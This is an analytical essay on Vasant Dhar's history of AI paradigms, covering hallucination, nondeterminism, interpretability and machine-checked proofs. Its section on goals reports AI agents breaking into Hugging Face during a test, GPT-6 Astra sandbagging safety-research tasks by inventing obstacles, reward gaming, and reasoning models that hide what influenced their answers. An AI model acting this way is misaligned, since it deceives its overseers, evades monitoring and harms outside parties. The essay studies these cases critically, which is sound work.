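The journalist Karen Hao dated the first shift later, to the late 1990s and early 2000s. In *We analyzed 16,625 papers to figure out where AI is headed next*, Hao (2019) tracked the words in abstracts from the AI section of an online preprint archive between 1993 and 2018. "Logic", "constraint" and "rule" declined most as the field moved to machine learning. Neural networks were then one of several competing learning methods until they overtook the others in the early 2010s, which is good evidence for a separate second stage. Hao also found a third shift, to reinforcement learning, after DeepMind's program AlphaGo began beating professional Go players in 2015. The archive holds only a fraction of each year's research and starts after the expert systems boom, so it is a poor guide to when that boom ended.

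*Characterising Research Areas in the field of AI* (Belfiore, Salatino and Osborne, 2022) grouped the topics of 257,000 papers from 1990 to early 2022 into themes, and rated each theme by how well developed it was and how closely it was connected to others. Expert systems were already declining in 1990–94, and deep learning was a niche in 2010–14 and a leading theme from 2015. Both results fit the order of Dhar's stages. However, reasoning and logic programming led from 1995 to 2004, well after expert systems had declined. Genetic algorithms, which improve solutions by imitating mutation and selection, led from 1995 to 2009 but are not part of any of Dhar's stages. The search for papers used phrases such as "machine learning" and "deep learning" but not "expert system", which may have made older methods look weaker than they were.

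The counts agree best on deep learning. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026), which covers 2000 to 2024, found that the number of papers at 13 leading conferences grew much faster after 2015. However, a boom in papers could happen without a change of paradigm.

*What We Talk About When We Talk About LMs* (Zhu and Rzeszotarski, 2024) provides the most useful count for the fourth stage. Among 7,650 papers from ten language-research conferences between 2020 and 2023, the share that mentioned language models rose from 35% to 84%. The models that researchers meant by the term also changed. At one large annual conference, BERT and models based on it fell from 55% of all mentions of named models in 2020 to 25% in 2023, while the GPT family rose from 5% to 30%.

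Both families are pre-trained, so they belong to the same stage in Dhar's scheme. But researchers usually trained BERT further for each task, whereas they could give the later GPT models instructions in plain words. So the flexibility that Dhar considers new became common some years after pre-training did. In the quarter of papers with the least content about language models, the older BERT family still made up over 40% of mentions in 2023, which supports his point about coexistence. The study covers only four years and counts model names, so it shows which models researchers discussed but not how they used them.

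### Whether a fifth stage has begun

Whether the fourth stage has ended depends on which of Dhar's two wordings applies. Under the preprint's wording, the current paradigm has to "give way", so the stage ends when a rival displaces it. Under the published essay's wording, the paradigm can "accommodate others", so it can absorb almost any new method and the stage might never end.

The strongest candidate for a fifth stage is learning from experience. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton argue that human data is running out as a source of progress, and that AI systems will increasingly learn from the results of their own actions. One of their examples is DeepMind's AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 human-written proofs and then produced 100 million more by working with a proof checker. Reasoning models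 such as DeepSeek-R1 are an intermediate case because they learn first from human text and then from rewards for correct answers.

By Dhar's own criteria, learning from experience looks like a new stage. It adds the system's own attempts as a source of data, and it eases the bottleneck created by the limited supply of good human text. The exemplar is still the deep neural network, but Dhar counted general intelligence as a new stage even though its exemplar was the same. In his August 2026 interview he nevertheless placed self-improving AI inside the fourth stage. This is consistent with "accommodate others", but he needs a reason to count the move to pre-training as a paradigm shift and the move to learning from experience as a development within a paradigm.

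Some sceptics think that language models will never lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities, and conclude that AGI must be far away because it needs a new paradigm. The blogger Scott Alexander disputes the conclusion in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026). He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted *a* years will probably last about *a* more. A formula that reproduces his estimates is

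$$P(\text{wait longer than } t \text{ years}) = \frac{a}{a+t}$$

The transformer appeared nine years before he wrote, so there is an even chance of an equally important advance within nine years and a 25% chance within three. For an advance as large as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, there is a 25% chance within about five years. He adds that developers have already built the computing power that a new method would need, and that they will look seriously for one only when larger language models stop improving.

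The argument shows that "we need a new paradigm" doesn't imply "we have decades". But the numbers are fragile because they depend on which advances count as landmarks. Alexander's list has nothing between the multi-layer perceptron of 1967 and the deep learning of 2010. Someone who applied the rule in 1976 would have expected to wait about nine years but would have waited 34. The rule gives a wait that long about a one-in-five chance.

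Past shifts have also led forecasters to expect new ones too soon. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos told Hao in 2019 that the era of deep learning might soon end, because a different technique had dominated each decade. At the end of 2026, the leading models are still deep neural networks.

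## Reliability, explanation and trust

Dhar attributes hallucination to uncurated data and opacity to the spread of knowledge across billions of weights. He says the lack of a fixed purpose creates a risk of hidden goals, and adds that people don't expect a machine's answers to vary. These claims matter for his history of AI because faults that come with pre-training itself could cause the crisis he warns of, whereas engineers can repair other faults within normal science.

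### Hallucination

Dhar told Baker that language models are "designed to be sensible" and that truth is an afterthought, which companies try to add by paying people to correct the output. He dislikes the word "hallucination" because a model makes up its true answers in the same way as its false ones.

Cleaner data would not solve the problem, according to Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They assume that every statement in the training data is true, and prove that a pre-trained model will still produce false ones. The proof turns the model into a judge of whether statements are true. If there are |*E*| plausible false statements, the judge accepts a statement when the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|. The test is an even mix of true statements and random false ones. The model's own error rate then has a lower limit:

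$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{judge}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here |*V*| is the number of true statements, and δ, which is usually small after pre-training, measures how badly the model's probabilities fit the data.

Suppose one person's birthday never appears in the data. There are 365 possible statements, one true and 364 false. A model with no information about the birthday gives each date a probability of 1/365, which is just below 1/364, so the judge rejects them all. This is correct for the false dates and wrong for the true one, which gives an error rate of one half on the even mix. In this case δ is zero, so the model must be wrong at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, of the time, which is also how often a blind guess is wrong.

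A model that always answered "I don't know" would avoid the error, but it would imitate its training text poorly. Facts that appear only once in that text are nearly as hard to get right as missing ones. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the data, Kalai and colleagues expect a pre-trained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

Dhar is still right that bad data makes things worse, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. But repeating a falsehood from the data is a different fault from inventing one, and some of the theory covers only invented falsehoods. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier framework, on which they built, defines a fact as something that belongs in the source documents. A model that repeated an error from Wikipedia would not be hallucinating by that definition.

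Further training could teach models to admit ignorance, but the usual tests discourage it. A test that gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know" always rewards guessing. Kalai and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds some level *t*, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a mistake. A model with a probability *p* of being right then gains from answering only if

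$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0, \quad\text{that is, if } p > t.$$

With *t* at 0.9, a mistake costs nine points, so a guess at a birthday no longer pays.

One benchmark that does penalize mistakes shows rapid progress. The score on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a set of factual questions, is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that even the best models scored only slightly above zero. By autumn 2026 the top score was 54, although the company had removed questions that had become too easy. The leader, a version of Gemini 4, had a "hallucination rate" of 11%, meaning it gave a wrong answer to 11% of the questions it did not get right. These figures imply that it answered about 59% of all questions correctly and 5% wrongly, and mostly declined the rest. The most accurate model, Claude Fable 5.1,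 got 68% right but had a lower score because it made more mistakes.

Progress is slower in stopping language models from sometimes recommending software packages that don't exist. Programs often rely on ready-made packages, so an attacker can publish a harmful one under the invented name. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) tested five models and found that between 3.63% and 5.02% of the packages they mentioned were invented, compared with 3.59% for the best model of 2024. None of the five was among the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better. The results also depend on the measure used. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest share of invented packages but the lowest share of faulty responses, because it refused almost a third of the requests.

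Companies' own figures need more caution. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) reported that OpenAI published a hallucination rate of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra on launch day, changed it to 2% within hours, and had restored 4.2% by the next evening. Two Stanford researchers told her that OpenAI's technical report did not state how many questions the test contained.

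### Consistency

Most of the variation Dhar complains of is deliberate. A chatbot usually picks its next word at random, in proportion to the probabilities the model assigns, because this makes its writing less repetitive. Operators can make it always pick the most probable word, but the answers still vary.

Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traced the remaining variation to the way servers handle requests. The company asked a large Chinese model, Qwen3, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times with the random choice switched off, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens (words or pieces of words), but then 992 said Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City".

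Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can affect the total. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because rounding removes the 0.1. If it does the subtraction first, it gets 0.1. A server processes requests from many users in batches, and the size of a batch can change the order in which it adds the numbers for each request. When two possible next words have almost the same probability, a tiny difference in the totals can reverse their ranking and change which word the model picks, which then affects the rest of the answer.

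Thinking Machines rewrote the calculations so that their order no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 answers came out the same. The new calculations were slower. In a test on a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42. Within weeks, LMSYS had built the method into SGLang, a widely used program for running language models (*Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*, 2025). This part of Dhar's complaint is therefore an engineering problem with a known solution that did not require a new paradigm.

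However, repeatability does not make an answer correct. A perfectly repeatable model could give the same wrong birthday 1,000 times, while both versions of Feynman's birthplace were true because Queens is part of New York City. The fix also would not have helped when ChatGPT reversed its advice on shares for Dhar and Sedoc, because they had changed the wording of the question. People expect a good adviser to give the same advice when they rephrase a question. To do that, a model has to respond to the question's meaning rather than its exact words.

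### Opacity

Mycin could show a doctor the rule that led it to ask a question, and Internist's replies were terse but accurate. A language model can explain its answer far more fluently, but its explanation is not guaranteed to describe the computation that produced the answer.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic tried to read that computation directly. They replaced parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a substitute network built from more readable "features", each of which tends to respond to one recognisable concept, and traced how the features influenced one another on the way to an answer. In one case, they described a pregnant woman with high blood pressure and other symptoms, and asked the model which further question would be most useful. It suggested asking about disturbed vision. Features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication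 of pregnancy, had become active although the prompt never named the disease. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model suggested a different question. This is good evidence that the diagnosis helped to produce the answer, and it is the kind of reason Internist's users could get.

In the same study, the model misdescribed its own work. To add 36 and 59, it used one set of features to estimate the total and another to find the last digit. When the researchers asked how it had got 95, it described the standard method of carrying the one. It had presumably learned that explanation from text, separately from the method it used.

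Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those traces captured only a fraction of what the model did. Dhar's word "smeared" is fair, but he was too pessimistic if he meant that nobody could recover any of the knowledge. Partial recovery still offers much less than Mycin did, since Mycin could show the relevant rule in every case.

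Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer, which can make it easier to see how they reached the answer. This text is useful evidence of the influences it mentions, but a model may also have relied on something it left out. Chen, Benton and colleagues tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one option. When the models changed their answers to match the hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

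### Proofs that a machine can check

In his preprint, Dhar suggested merging symbolic and neural methods, which has since proved a good way to get true answers in mathematics. A neural network writes a proof in Lean, a symbolic language in which every step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. A small program checks each step and rejects any that doesn't follow, so hallucinated steps don't get into an accepted proof.

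By late 2026 this combination had produced major results. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs, with Lean versions, of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP that had been open since the late 1970s. Scott Aaronson described them in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). A month earlier, the company Axiom Math had announced a machine-checked version of a human proof about 15,000 pages long in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026). The AI agents that wrote it found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor, so the machine-checked version met a higher standard of correctness than the original.

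Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but a person still has to check that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. The method also works only in subjects with exact rules, so it can't verify a diagnosis of pneumonia, for example, which no one can write as a theorem.

Many mathematicians also argue that the goal of mathematics is understanding rather than correctness. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), 25 Fields Medalists, including Terence Tao, accepted that AI can now solve major problems. They argued that solving problems is only a proxy for understanding, and that AI companies' race to solve famous ones harms mathematics. Dhar makes a similar point about biology, where programs accurately predict the folded shapes of proteins but do little to explain the mechanisms involved.

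The protein program's knowledge is hidden in its weights, whereas anyone can inspect every line of a Lean proof. But a mathematician may read thousands of correct lines without learning why the theorem is true. Making AI's reasoning visible alone would therefore not satisfy the medallists, or make up for the loss of explanation that Dhar, following Laudan, admits.

### Goals nobody chose

Something close to what Dhar had feared happened in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models. METR's August report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 700 agents had joined the attack and that their main aim seemed to be to learn how the test was scored. Nobody had given them that aim. It was a sub-goal in Dhar's sense, a step that looked useful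 for reaching the goal they did have.

But the incident doesn't support his explanation, which is that general systems lack the fixed purpose of earlier ones. These agents had a narrow task, and single-purpose systems have also found unwanted ways to succeed, as Clark and Amodei showed in *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016). They trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points, and it learned to circle a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly without finishing the race. In both cases the problem was that the score didn't match what people wanted. Generality gave the agents a wider choice of means than the boat program had, including breaking into another company.

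OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) reports that, on matched coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra completed about 16% of the graded items when OpenAI presented the work as research on making AI more capable, and about 10% when it was presented as safety research. An earlier model showed almost no such gap. Staff had seen GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles.

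The drop was associated with ethical doubts about the tasks. Some tasks involved teaching models to evade monitoring, and OpenAI thought that openly refusing many of the tasks would arguably have been right. Its automatic monitors mostly missed the problem, and it did not find the exact cause. This is better evidence for Dhar's worry about hidden goals than the break-in is, because a single poor piece of work looks like an ordinary failure, and only a comparison of many matched tasks revealed the pattern. It is unclear whether the model had a "goal" of its own or only a learned reluctance that it failed to express openly.

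By late 2025, Dhar had shifted his attention to a more gradual risk. He told Baker that machines "don't have to be evil for them to take over", because people may hand them power little by little without noticing. Unlike in the "save the planet" scenario, the machine would only have to be useful, not have a dangerous plan. His example was hiring, where software already screens applicants' CVs and increasingly conducts the interviews. He also imagined a program that runs a business so well that it carries on after its owner dies, and asked whether it should be able to sign contracts or dismiss the board.

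### How often it errs and what an error costs

In *When to Trust Robots with Decisions, and When Not To* (2016), which predates the essay, Dhar complained that people had no framework for choosing which decisions to hand over to algorithms. He proposed asking how predictable the problem is and how serious each error would be. His 2025 book plots these two factors on a chart called the "trust heatmap", which the newsletter Acronym describes. Frequent errors are tolerable if they are minor, and serious errors are tolerable if they are rare enough.

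He told Baker that this explains why he let a program trade his money but hesitated to let one drive his car. As an invented example, suppose a trading program is wrong 48% of the time and wins or loses $100 on each trade. Its errors cost an average of $48 per trade and its successes bring in $52, so it makes $4. Suppose also that a driverless car makes a fatal mistake once in 100 million decisions, which is the 99.999999% accuracy Dhar mentions, and that a death costs $10 million. Its errors then cost an average of 10 cents per decision.

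The car's errors look trivial next to the trading program's when measured by average loss, yet Dhar trusts only the program. He reasons that small losses cancel out over many trades, while nothing makes up for a death. So the rule must give extra weight to losses that people can't recover from, rather than simply multiply the error rate by the size of the loss.

An accuracy rate also means little unless we know whether it is measured per decision, per mile or per some other unit. If the car makes ten such decisions per mile, eight nines of accuracy would be far too low, because the car would kill ten people per 100 million miles, while American drivers kill a little over one.

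The heatmap's two axes omit that comparison with human drivers, and people tend to neglect it too. Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?* describes an experiment in which participants chose between their own forecasts and those of an algorithm that always followed the best possible strategy. As the task became less predictable, they became more likely to prefer their own forecasts, even when they knew that the algorithm did better on average, because they thought their own had a better chance of being exactly right. People following the predictability half of Dhar's rule would behave the same way, and it made the participants' forecasts worse. A problem that is hard for a machine may be even harder for a person. Association for Psychological Science's *A Cloudy Future* quotes researchers who noted that most Americans would be uncomfortable in a self-driving car, although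 early adoption could save hundreds of thousands of lives.

### Distrust and use

Dhar calls trust "the key barrier" to widespread adoption. Yet more than a billion people use AI, and in the United States heavy use has coexisted with deep unease. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. Our World in Data compared five surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026), and cited a Quinnipiac poll in which 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

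Distrust of this kind does not seem to have blocked adoption, since far fewer people would be using AI if it had. But the poll questions are mainly about AI's speed and its dangers to society, and someone can fear both and still trust a chatbot's answer to an everyday question. The narrower reading of Dhar's claim, which covers only important decisions, fits his own rule better but is harder to test. AP-NORC found that 21% of adults had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue before the November elections, but this doesn't show whether the others distrusted AI or had no need of it.

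The claim is also hard to reconcile with his later worry that people are handing over power without noticing. If they are, the danger is too little distrust. His hiring example suggests how adoption can go ahead without trust. An employer who lets software screen CVs loses little from a mistake, because another good candidate will usually turn up. The rejected applicant bears most of the harm and has no say in whether the software is used.
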